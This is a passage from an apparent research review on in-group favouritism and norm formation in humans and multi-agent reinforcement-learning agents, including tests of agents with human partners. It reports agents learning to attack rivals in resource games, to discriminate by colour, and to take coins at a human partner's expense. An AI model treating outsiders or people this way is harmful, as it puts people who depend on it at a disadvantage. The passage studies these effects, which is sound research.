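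Expectations about the partner also matter in some situations. In *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, 2026), 287 people chose between a safe option that always paid 100 yen and a cooperative one that paid 200 yen if the partner also cooperated and nothing otherwise. Cooperating therefore earns more on average than the safe option if the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. People cooperated with 78% of in-group partners, 71% of partners whose group they did not know and 66% of out-group partners. Their predictions of what the partner would do followed almost the same pattern (81%, 71% and 67%). However, participants made these predictions after choosing, so they may have adjusted them to match their choices. The theory also doesn't explain why people cooperated less with out-group partners than with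 unknown ones, a difference that Imagawa and colleagues acknowledge may be due to chance.

Expected returns do not fully explain why people favour their own group. Romano and colleagues told participants that some of their decisions would appear online under a pseudonym and that others would stay private. People gave more in public but favoured compatriots equally in both cases, which a concern for reputation would not predict. Identity may also matter more in groups whose members have a history together. Makimura and Yamagishi (2003), in a Japanese-language study of dividing rewards between groups, repeated the experiment by Karp and colleagues with groups whose members interacted. Participants now favoured their own group even when they could expect nothing from the others, though the results as a whole fitted neither theory. Agent societies resemble these groups more than Tajfel's, because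 their members also interact repeatedly.

### What widens the circle

If people cooperate with those they expect something back from, trade and reliable institutions should lead them to cooperate with more people. Some evidence comes from small-scale societies. Joseph Henrich's team ran economic games with 1,762 people in 15 societies on five continents. According to Christian Jarrett's summary for the British Psychological Society, people in every society would give up some of their own winnings to punish unfairness, but their willingness to do so varied between cultures.

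In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich and colleagues examined why fairness and punishment vary among 15 populations of foragers, herders, farmers and wage workers. They measured dependence on markets by the share of calories that people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. Where this share was higher, people made fairer offers. Members of a world religion, such as Christianity or Islam, also made fairer offers, although not in every game. In the dictator game, the share that people gave away was predicted to be roughly 23 percentage points higher with fully purchased food and a world religion than with no purchased food and a local religion. People in larger communities were more willing to punish.

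These results are correlational. Markets may teach people to be fair to strangers, but fair communities may also find it easier to trade. Gurven and colleagues (2008) point out that market involvement predicts differences in average offers between societies but does not consistently explain who is more generous within a society. This casts some doubt on the idea that individuals learn fairness from their own dealings in markets, though a whole community could still adopt a norm that spreads through trade. The recipients were also anonymous members of the giver's own community, so the games tested fairness without a personal relationship, not fairness to another group.

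Romano and colleagues found that how much people give overall is distinct from how much they favour compatriots. Average giving ranged from 34% of the units in Japan to 49% in Bolivia, and was higher in nations where people can form new relationships easily. But the extra amount given to compatriots had no significant relationship with the rule of law, effective government or religiosity. Good institutions may therefore raise what everyone receives without making people less partial. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, however, found less favouritism in countries with effective governments, and more in religious and individualistic ones. The studies may disagree because Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup used artificial groups, while Romano and colleagues used national ones. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup also compared only 20 countries, and effective governments tend to accompany many other things, such as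 wealth.

Some researchers argue that belief in a god who watches and punishes can make people act fairly even where no human could observe them. Lang and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, tested this with 2,228 people, who divided money between themselves, people nearby and people far away. Those who described their god as more watchful and punishing favoured local people less and shared more with distant members of their own religion. Their treatment of people from other religions varied from place to place. Belief in such gods may therefore lead people to include distant fellow believers in their group while still distinguishing them from outsiders.

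This evidence is also correlational, and attempts to establish cause have had mixed results. Gomes and McCullough (2015) tried to repeat an experiment in which religious words made people more generous in a dictator game, and found no effect. The historical record is disputed too. Whitehouse and colleagues (2019) argued in Nature that moralising gods appeared only after societies had become large and complex, but they retracted the paper after critics showed that the result depended on treating missing records as evidence that such gods were absent.

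Research on moral expansiveness measures the boundary of moral concern more directly. In *Moral Expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) asked people to place 30 entities, from relatives and foreigners to animals and plants, in an inner circle of moral concern, an outer circle, the fringes or outside altogether. These placements score 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, for a total between 0 and 90. People with higher scores said they were more willing to make sacrifices for others, even after the study accounted for existing measures of moral attitudes. Unlike economic games with human partners, the scale covers beings that can never repay a favour. But placing an animal in a circle requires no sacrifice, and the scores describe how people differ without showing what would make someone's circle grow.

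### From human groups to AI agents

Yamagishi's explanation applies to AI agents more readily than Tajfel and Turner's, because an agent trained by reward can learn who returns favours even if it has no self-image. Language models may also imitate the group loyalty in their training text without having the motives behind it.

If AI agents did acquire something like a group identity, their main rivals might be other agents rather than humans. Tajfel and Turner argue that groups compete with those they regard as comparable, and in an experiment with students, Turner found that groups were more biased against similar groups than dissimilar ones on some measures. By this reasoning, agents would compare themselves with another company's agents before people. Humans would then face less competition from agents, but that wouldn't give agents a reason to help them.

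The strangers in these experiments were also people much like the givers, with similar needs and a sense of fairness that both sides recognised. Even the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, outsiders to each other, could understand how much 10 kina mattered to the other group. Humans may lack these advantages among AI agents, because an agent trained only with other agents has no comparable basis for understanding human needs.

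Outside the laboratory, human norms widened to include more people partly through trade and through institutions, such as courts, that made dealings with strangers safer. They also often widened to include groups that could resist exclusion. Workers could strike, colonies could fight for independence, and enslaved people in Saint-Domingue revolted and founded Haiti. It is hard to tell from such cases how much of the change came from moral concern and how much from pressure by the excluded groups.

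In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer attributes much of the spread of moral concern beyond the group to reasoning. People who justify their conduct to one another need reasons that others can accept, and it is difficult to explain why those reasons should apply only within the group. Agents trained purely on reward don't exchange reasons in this way. Language-model agents can, but their arguments protect others only if they also change how the agents act.

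In human societies, animals are probably the closest parallel to powerless outsiders, since they cannot trade with people, organise against them or argue their own case. Campaigners have still won laws against cruelty in many countries, so people can extend some protection without expecting a return. The same countries allow farmers to raise and kill animals in enormous numbers, often in poor conditions, because better treatment would make food more expensive. Moral arguments might likewise persuade AI agents to protect people who had no power over them only when doing so required little sacrifice.

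## Norms learned by reinforcement-learning agents

An agent that learns only from reward begins with no concept of a norm, a punishment or even another agent. It changes its behaviour by trial and error to collect more points, so moral arguments have no effect on it. Populations of such agents can still learn to punish rule-breakers and avoid forbidden food. Most of the founding experiments date from 2017 to 2022 and used worlds that resemble simple video games. Work from 2025 and 2026 is largely about reputation.

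### Markov games and social dilemmas

Researchers usually describe these worlds as Markov games. A Markov game has:

- a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment
- a set of actions for each player
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once everyone has acted
- an observation rule, which determines how much of the state each player sees
- a reward function for each player.

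A player's policy is the rule that turns what it sees into an action. Training adjusts the policy of player i to raise its expected total reward,

V_i = E[r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + …]

where r_i(t) is the player's reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. V_i contains the rewards of player i and of nobody else. Other players matter to it only because they affect what happens next.

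*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) treats cooperation as a property of a whole policy rather than a single move. The researchers classify policies as cooperative or defecting by some measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. They then pair the policies and record the long-run payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S) gives players a reason to defect.

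In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples, and either can fire a beam that removes the other for a while after two hits. Firing earns no points, but the agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce, because removing a rival left more for them. They fired less when apples were plentiful. Agents with larger neural networks attacked more, since aiming at a rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, where two wolves earn more by hunting together, agents with larger networks cooperated more, because cooperation was the harder skill to learn. Larger networks helped the agents learn behavior that was profitable and difficult, whether or not it was good for the other player.

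### A resource that collapses

Apples in Gathering grow back on a timer, however many the agents take. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch that agents have stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can again fire a beam, which removes any agent it hits for 25 steps.

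An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. For about the first 900 episodes, agents in groups were too unskilled to do much damage, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at harvesting that they destroyed the supply about halfway through each episode, and collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random. The harvest recovered from around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

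In a simulation by Perolat and colleagues, agents harvesting apples learned to shoot one another with a beam that temporarily removed the target from the game. They did this first when apples were scarce and later even when there were plenty. With some agents out of the game at any moment, the rest could harvest freely without exhausting the supply. An observer who saw only the size of the harvest might therefore conclude that the agents had learned a norm of moderation. When the researchers disabled the beam, the harvest was much less sustainable. When they gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, it took over a territory, kept the others out and collected more than they did.

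These agents have no in-group to favour. They would treat a newcomer as they treat each other, as a rival worth removing. Sustainable use of a resource is therefore poor evidence that its users would leave any of it for someone else.

### Learning what the group punishes

A norm needs some shared expectation about what deserves punishment. Leibo and colleagues argue in their theory of appropriateness that a sanction works mainly by informing everyone who sees or hears of it, whereas an ordinary reward or penalty in reinforcement learning changes only the agent that receives it. In the study by Vinitsky and colleagues, agents see every sanction in a public record, so they can learn from what happens to others. The record also shows when an agent could have punished another but did not, which counts as approval.

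From this record, each agent's classifier learns to predict the probability Ψ that the group would punish the behaviour in view. The motivation to punish in line with the group is an extra reward on top of the points from the game:

- +α if it punishes and Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it punishes and Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not punish.

In the main experiments β was twice α, so punishing against the group's pattern carried a large penalty. The extra reward depends only on agreement with the group, so agents can earn it under any pattern of punishment.

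The larger of the two test games has 16 agents and a field of red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone can eat more if the agents replant the field in one colour. But half the agents get double points from red berries and half from green, so they disagree about which colour to plant. Each would also rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey once it has been eating, which makes free riders easy to spot. Agents can punish each other with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards costs it 10 points and removes it for another 25 steps.

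Vinitsky and colleagues ran this game 20 times and compared the agents with others that had the same learning algorithm but no extra reward for agreeing with the group. The agents with the extra reward made one colour dominant over more than half of the field on average, and their total points rose even after penalties. They punished about as often as the comparison agents, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they punished. Results also improved in a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did worse than those with the full public record, but better than those without a classifier.

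Which norm a population learns is largely an accident. If agents' random early behaviour happens to punish those that plant red berries slightly more than others, the classifiers learn the pattern and the extra reward amplifies it. Some populations settled on blue berries, although no agent preferred blue to red or green. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

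Such a norm benefits the agents that eat from the field and spares those that plant the dominant colour. A visitor that ate without planting would turn grey and look like a free rider. The classifier works from a single image, so it could not distinguish a visitor unable to plant from a member that refused to.

Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that people could sanction machines through the same channel machines use with one another, as drivers might honk at self-driving cars. People who did this from the start would help form the norm and would no longer be outsiders. However, the researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps because the gains faded if training continued. Someone who first objected after that could still teach an agent to avoid punishment, but could not change what the agents punished in one another.

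### How an arbitrary rule helps enforcement

Vinitsky's agents learn both what to punish and how to punish it. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fixed the rules in advance, so the agents had to learn only how to enforce and follow them.

Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of twelve, look for berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, every berry it eats from then on is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is very hard for it to learn which colour is poisonous. Agents can also punish each other with a beam, which normally takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

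The experiment had three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one appeared in a different colour to the others. An agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In the third, a harmless berry was also taboo. Köster and colleagues call this second taboo a "silly rule" because breaking it has no bad effects apart from the punishment.

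Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. They learned to avoid it under either set of rules, because punishment followed the mistake much sooner than the poison took effect. Total points also ended up higher, despite the points lost through punishment. In the middle of training, populations that also had the silly rule did better than those with only the useful one. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations per condition. The advantage was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the sixth-period result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

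This happens because agents can use the same enforcement skill for every rule but must learn to comply with each rule separately. An agent chases and hits rule-breakers in much the same way whichever berry they ate. A second taboo leads to more violations early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing. Once they punish reliably, all the agents learn faster which berries to avoid.

To check this, Köster and colleagues turned off learning and put agents one at a time in an empty room with one object. Agents from silly-rule populations were quicker to fire at a marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. Across populations with only the useful rule, more punishment early in training was correlated with less poisoning later (r = −0.79). The correlation was weaker across populations with both rules (r = −0.39) and may have been due to chance.

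*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which introduced the distinction between silly and important rules, had already found that groups with more silly rules get higher payoffs if the rules impose no burden. In that model, silly rules helped by letting members see whether their group still enforces its rules.

The taboo on eating poisonous berries protects anyone who would otherwise eat them, which could include a newcomer. But the points an agent earns for punishing do not depend on whether the target is a member of the group, knew the rule or did any harm. If the environment had marked outsiders instead of agents that ate taboo berries, the same payoffs would have trained the agents to punish outsiders.

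Practice at enforcement can protect a visitor who breaks no rules. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), some populations with only the useful rule relapsed into shooting unmarked agents, while populations with both rules did not. The benefit from the silly rule varied with the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect. It tended to be larger in more crowded worlds and when the poison was harder to identify, though not consistently.

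Some arbitrary rules are more consequential than a ban on one berry. Li and colleagues built 50 such rules into NormGym, of which 12 govern which places an agent may enter and 11 govern how agents divide shared resources. The newcomer must do all the adapting, since the residents are not tasked with finding out what it needs.

### Choosing partners by colour

Agents may also treat newcomers according to their appearance. Statistical discrimination means judging individuals by a visible trait that has correlated with some quality, without liking or disliking the group. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) studied it with a boat race.

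Six players repeatedly cross a river in two-player boats to reach apples. Efficient rowing works only if both partners do it. A partner that flails slows the boat and makes an efficient rower lose points. Every player is purple or teal, which is easy to see. Each also wears a small badge that identifies it for the rest of the episode, so an agent could in principle remember who rowed well.

Each learner trained in a community of 20 players whose behaviour was already fixed. Half of the players cooperated, and half were purple and the rest teal. The 11 types of community differed only in how colour was related to behaviour. At one extreme all the cooperators were purple, at the other they were all teal, and in the middle colour and behaviour were unrelated. The researchers then tested each learner for 50 episodes with unfamiliar players whose colour had no relation to their behaviour.

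They measured discrimination with the index

D = |PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|

where PC is the number of times the learner shared a boat with a purple cooperator, TD the number of times with a teal defector, and so on. If a learner rode 20 times with purple cooperators, 20 with purple defectors and 5 with each kind of teal player, D would be 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. Agents that choose purely by colour score between about 28 and 48, and those that choose purely by behaviour score between −48 and −28. Random choice gives a score between −10 and 10.

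| Learner | Races per episode | D in first race | D in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| without memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| with memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| with memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Learners with memory became less discriminatory during an episode, and a longer series of races reduced discrimination in learners with and without memory. But learners from the most biased communities still scored close to the maximum for discrimination, and even the most capable learners did not reliably ignore colour once it was no longer informative.

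Relying on colour also lowered the agents' reward. In the researchers' mathematical model, an agent earns 3 when both partners cooperate and 0 when it cooperates with a defector, and half of its first choices turn out well. Over eight rounds, an agent that always chooses by colour earns 12 on average. One that chooses by colour only once, then watches everybody and picks known cooperators, earns 22.5. The trained agents behaved more like the first, although they could see everything they needed to do better. Losing reward may therefore not be enough to make agents stop misjudging outsiders.

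People would differ from software agents in obvious ways, such as by replying more slowly. If slow partners had usually been less useful during training, agents might avoid a person who would have been an excellent partner. The researcher who joins the computing pool for one afternoon would have little time to correct that impression. The bias could also favour people if the ones agents met in training had been unusually reliable, but the agents would still be choosing people for their usefulness.

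The learners' bias grew roughly in proportion to their community's bias. The mathematical model had predicted a worse outcome, with agents fully exploiting even a weak correlation. Even modest exposure to cooperative people during training might therefore reduce the bias.

Group bias can arise even when appearance is uninformative. In *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019), simulated players with arbitrary tags estimate from experience how likely others are to cooperate. They come to favour their own group if they see members of the other group as all alike, probably because one bad experience then counts against everyone in it. By contrast, *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds the bias in. When an agent receives a message, it adds a fixed amount b to its perceived agreement if the sender belongs to its own class, and subtracts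 b if not. Such a model can be used to study the effects of favouritism, but not whether learning would produce it.

### Reputation and the unknown partner

Agents that judge partners by their individual records should need to rely less on appearance, but an outsider may have no record. How the agents treat the outsider then depends largely on how they handle missing information. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), randomly paired agents play a donation game and see a partner's reputation, good or bad, with probability q. Otherwise, they treat the partner as good.

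This default protects strangers because agents can't distinguish them from partners with a good reputation. An agent in this model has only four possible observations, which combine its own reputation with its assessment of the partner. An agent that has learned to help good partners will therefore help strangers too, and it could not learn to treat strangers worse even if doing so would earn it more reward. However, the researchers chose this default, and agents that could tell "unknown" from "good" might learn to treat strangers worse.

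Other recent methods use reputation to change the learning process. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes LR2, a 2025 method that scales an agent's rewards by its reputation. Outsiders would benefit only if mistreating them damaged an agent's reputation among its peers, as in Masuda's model. *The Reciprocity Gradient* also examines whether a single agent, facing a fixed population, can find its best response purely by raising its own return. Such an agent helps others only for the sake of that return.

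In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation determines how much weight agents give to different sources of information as they learn, rather than rewarding cooperation directly. A person without a reputation might therefore have little influence on what the agents learn, though the study does not examine outsiders.

### Whose interests the reward includes

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) sets out when self-interested players will keep to a norm. In this theory, a norm prescribes what a player should do on seeing a signal and describes what the other player will do. The norm is consistent if following the prescription is each player's best response to the behaviour described.

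Two drivers meet at a junction, with payoffs chosen for illustration. Each gets 3 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. A traffic light always shows green to one driver and red to the other. The driver with the green light expects the other to stop, in which case going gives 4 and stopping gives 3. The driver with the red light expects the other to go, in which case stopping gives 1 and going gives 0. Neither gains by ignoring the light, so the norm of obeying it can persist without punishment.

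These payoffs don't include effects on a pedestrian at the same junction, so they would not change if the drivers' norm led them to run over pedestrians. The pedestrian is safe only if hitting someone lowers a driver's payoff or if the designers add a reason to stop.

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) compared two agents in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. One was trained on the task reward alone, while the other also received rewards for predictable outcomes, aligned values and awareness of who had the advantage. The second agent behaved in ways characteristic of successful human coordination, while the first performed poorly. The study concludes that such behaviour does not emerge from optimising the task alone. However, the extra rewards were for skill at working with others, not for moral consideration.

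Designers can also include other agents' welfare directly in the reward, as Alamdari and colleagues did. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent has an altruism level. At 0 it ignores the welfare of others, at 1 it values their welfare as much as its own, and at −1 it values harming them as much as helping itself. In the model, an agent's level is the same no matter which agent it is dealing with, which rules out favouritism between members. But the reward covers only outcomes for agents within the group, so an agent with an altruism level of 1 could still give no weight to a person outside it.

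## Tests of trained agents with new partners, including people

Researchers have taken agents out of the population they trained in and paired them with new partners, both programs and people. Most of these tests use games in which the partners share one score. An agent cannot gain at its partner's expense in such a game, so even an agent that values only its own score benefits from helping. Scores, whether low or high, therefore reflect the agent's skill and are poor evidence of whether it cares about its partner.

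### Self-play and private conventions

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. Let S(π, ρ) be the expected shared score when one player follows policy π and the other follows ρ. Self-play searches for the policy π that maximises S(π, π). When the agent plays with a new partner who follows ρ, its expected score is S(π, ρ), which was not used in training.

The two scores can differ greatly when several ways of coordinating work equally well. For example, two walkers who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. If an agent happens to step left slightly more often early in training, its copy avoids more collisions by stepping left too, and training strengthens the habit until both always keep left. Both agents will then collide with a stranger who keeps right.

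Some conventions are much harder to guess. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a player that hints "blue" to make its partner play the first card from the left. Copies of this player that share the code score well together, but a person would probably think the hint was about colour.

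Agents trained through self-play had already beaten human experts at games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why that success need not extend to teamwork. An opponent's mistake doesn't hurt an agent that expects perfect play, but a partner's mistake can. In the paper's competitive example, the agent chooses a move that should earn it 3 and gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, it chooses a move that should earn both players 8 but gets 1 because its partner makes a mistake.

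### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which many later studies also use. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each serving earns both cooks 20 points. The five kitchen layouts pose different problems, such as narrow passages or a counter that neither cook can cross.

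The researchers compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of other agents, and agents trained with a model of human play. They built the human model from recorded games between pairs of people, about 16 per kitchen. The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with their own kind and much worse with a separate model of human play.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning the agents' habits and adapting to them.

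In one ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction around the ring. They often collided with people who went the other way, and kept colliding until the person moved aside. The agents had probably never learned what to do when a partner came from the other side. This is a likelier explanation than rudeness, because the collisions also lowered the agents' own score.

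### Diplomacy learned from scratch

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and usually need temporary allies to make progress. In the no-press version they cannot talk, so they have to infer one another's plans from their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, which leaves nobody to ally with, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games. For the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another. If all seven play equally well, each should score 1/7, or about 14.3%.

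Two of the other agents, DipNet and the stronger SearchBot, had learned from human games. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games. Bakhtin and colleagues also built a self-play agent that started from networks trained on human games and kept using the original human-trained network to propose moves.

| Single player | Six other players | Single player's score |
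|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| human-initialised agent | DipNet | 45.6% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below par among copies of SearchBot. Among copies of the weaker DipNet it scored above par, but did only half as well as the agent whose training started from human play. One reason is that an order to support an ally's attack works only if it exactly matches the attack, so players who habitually support a different move from the one their ally makes get nothing from the alliance.

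The lower half of the table is closer to the situation of a person who enters an agent society. A single player with human-like habits gets almost nothing among six DORA agents. DORA from a second training run does hardly better, although the same method produced it, so the disadvantage comes from being a stranger to that particular population, not from hostility to humans. All seven players in these tests were programs, so the scores show how human-like moves fare. Real people might adapt, as they did in Overcooked.

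### Melting Pot

Melting Pot tests how well groups of agents cope with unfamiliar players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 game worlds and more than 80 test scenarios, for two to sixteen players. A research team trains its agents in one of the worlds for as long as it likes. The test then puts some of these agents, called focal players, in the same world with background players they have never met. The agents cannot learn further during the test.

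The main score is the average return of the focal players,

R = (1/m) Σ cᵢ Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is the expected return of player i, m is the number of focal players, and cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player. Suppose six focal players meet two strangers. If the six collect 10 points each and leave the strangers with nothing, the score is 10. If all eight collect 9, the score is 9. The first group does better on the test, although it has shut the strangers out.

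Leibo and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest also measuring the background players' returns, as an indication of how agents might affect humans. They tried this with selfish and prosocial versions of three learning algorithms. Selfish agents each maximised their own reward, while prosocial agents shared their rewards during training.

Background players earned more on average alongside prosocial agents. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry worlds, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task well enough to help anyone. So the agents' regard for fellow members also benefited strangers, even though training had rewarded them only for one another's returns. This is plausibly because the agents had never met an outsider and had no occasion to learn to treat one differently. Agents that had benefited from distinguishing members from outsiders might be less generous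 to strangers.

This analysis left out every scenario in which focal players outnumbered background players, the arrangement most like one person among many agents, because those scenarios had too few background players to measure reliably.

On the main score, prosocial agents generally did worse than selfish ones. In some worlds they had practised only with cooperative partners, and strangers who defected exploited them. A developer who chose agents by the main score would often pick the selfish version, even though the prosocial one was usually better for strangers. The exception was Clean Up, a game in which agents must clean a shared river for berries to grow. Only prosocial agents did significantly better than chance in that game.

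*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the same basic method and presents it as a way to study questions of human compatibility in simulation. A later contest tested entries from 23 teams in 51 new scenarios. In *Beyond the high score* (2025), Tešić, Zhao and colleagues used labels describing what each scenario demands to estimate which abilities explained the results. The top entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios labelled as requiring no prosocial ability, and some lower-scoring entries appeared better at reciprocating and following conventions. The winning entry used hand-written rules for each world. The labels are sparse, so the estimates for particular abilities are rough, but the contest shows how a high score on a test of cooperation can come from general competence.

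### Training with varied partners

An early remedy for private conventions was to make them useless during training. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) modifies self-play using a game's symmetries, such as the interchangeable colours in Hanabi. Training swaps the colours at random between partners, so a code that depends on "blue" fails. The resulting agents played Hanabi better with unfamiliar programs and could also play with people. But the designers have to supply the symmetries, which is harder in real-world settings than in a card game.

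Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, varied the partners instead. They trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, so that the agents would settle on different conventions, and saved copies of each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent π to maximise the average of S(π, ρ) over all the saved partners ρ. The saved partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

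With a model of human play, the new agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game when the agent's training partners included unskilled ones, compared with 4.7 when all were fully trained. In a study with 114 people, teams with the new agent delivered more soups than teams with any of the rival agents, including one trained on human data, and participants also preferred the new agent. One participant noticed that some partners moved around them while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". Strouse and colleagues caution that their method does not guarantee that an agent's behaviour will match its partners' intentions or welfare.

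Varying the kitchens during training also helps. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained on many layouts might have to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) confirmed this with self-play agents that could cooperate with new partners, including people, in kitchens they had never seen.

The best recent Overcooked result with people came from combining both kinds of variety. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a range of partners across computer-generated kitchens. The agent also had to predict what would happen next in the game, which requires anticipating the partner's moves to some degree. In tests with 73 people in two of the original kitchens, it scored significantly higher than five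 other methods, including those of Strouse and colleagues and the 2025 study, even though four of the five had trained in those kitchens and it had not. Participants also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

Zhang and colleagues found that the agent's internal state carried information about how skilled its partner was. In one situation, the agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was an expert, but finished filling another pot if the partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup would cook. This resembles making allowances for a weaker colleague, but it also raises the agent's own score, so it isn't evidence that the agent would make allowances when that lowered its score.

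*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes another training method that reduced agents' collisions with people in the game Overcooked. Teams of a person and an agent still generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience of the game.

### Keeping play close to human data

Training can also penalise an agent for departing from human habits. The agent then maximises

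expected reward − λ D(π, h)

where h is a policy that imitates people, D measures how far the agent's policy π is from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, the agent can adopt any convention that pays. With a very large λ, it simply imitates people, including their mistakes. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that agents with a penalty of this kind can predict human moves at least as well as pure imitators while playing much more strongly.

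*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared people who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours with two agents that used human data. Both agents played better with a wide range of strangers than these experts did. The experts still appeared to do better when paired with one another, although there were few games of each type. Many experienced players normally play with people they know, so the test did not favour them.

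Despite progress since then, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, still call coordination with people a significant open challenge. They offer a shared Hanabi test in which models trained on a large human dataset stand in for people. They have also released 3,079 games played by people to encourage methods that need little data.

### Games in which the agent can gain at a person's expense

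In three experiments with people, the agent could gain by treating its partner badly. Of these, *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) is the most informative about agents trained among themselves. It uses the game Coins, in which two players of different colours walk around a room and pick up coins in either colour. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is in their colour.

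McKee and colleagues trained all their agents by self-play. Selfish agents, which valued only their own points, learned to take every coin they could. About half the coins were the other player's colour, so each coin taken added 1 point and removed an average of 1, and the joint score stayed near zero. Prosocial agents, which aimed for a balance between their own reward and the other player's, learned to leave the other player's coins alone.

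The researchers then paired the agents with 501 people over three studies. In the first, each point was worth 10 cents, and an agent that took a coin in the person's colour gained a point and cost the person 20 cents. People rated the prosocial agents much warmer and preferred them as partners. One participant reported "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent, while others felt guilty for taking coins from a prosocial one.

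A prosocial agent gives up a point whenever it leaves a coin for the person, a sacrifice that Overcooked cannot test. The agents learned this restraint entirely among other agents, but their concern for the other player's reward came from the designers, and a person in the game looks like any other coloured player. Restraint learned among agents can therefore extend to people when the agents cannot tell them apart from other agents. The selfish agents' habit of taking everything also carried over to people.

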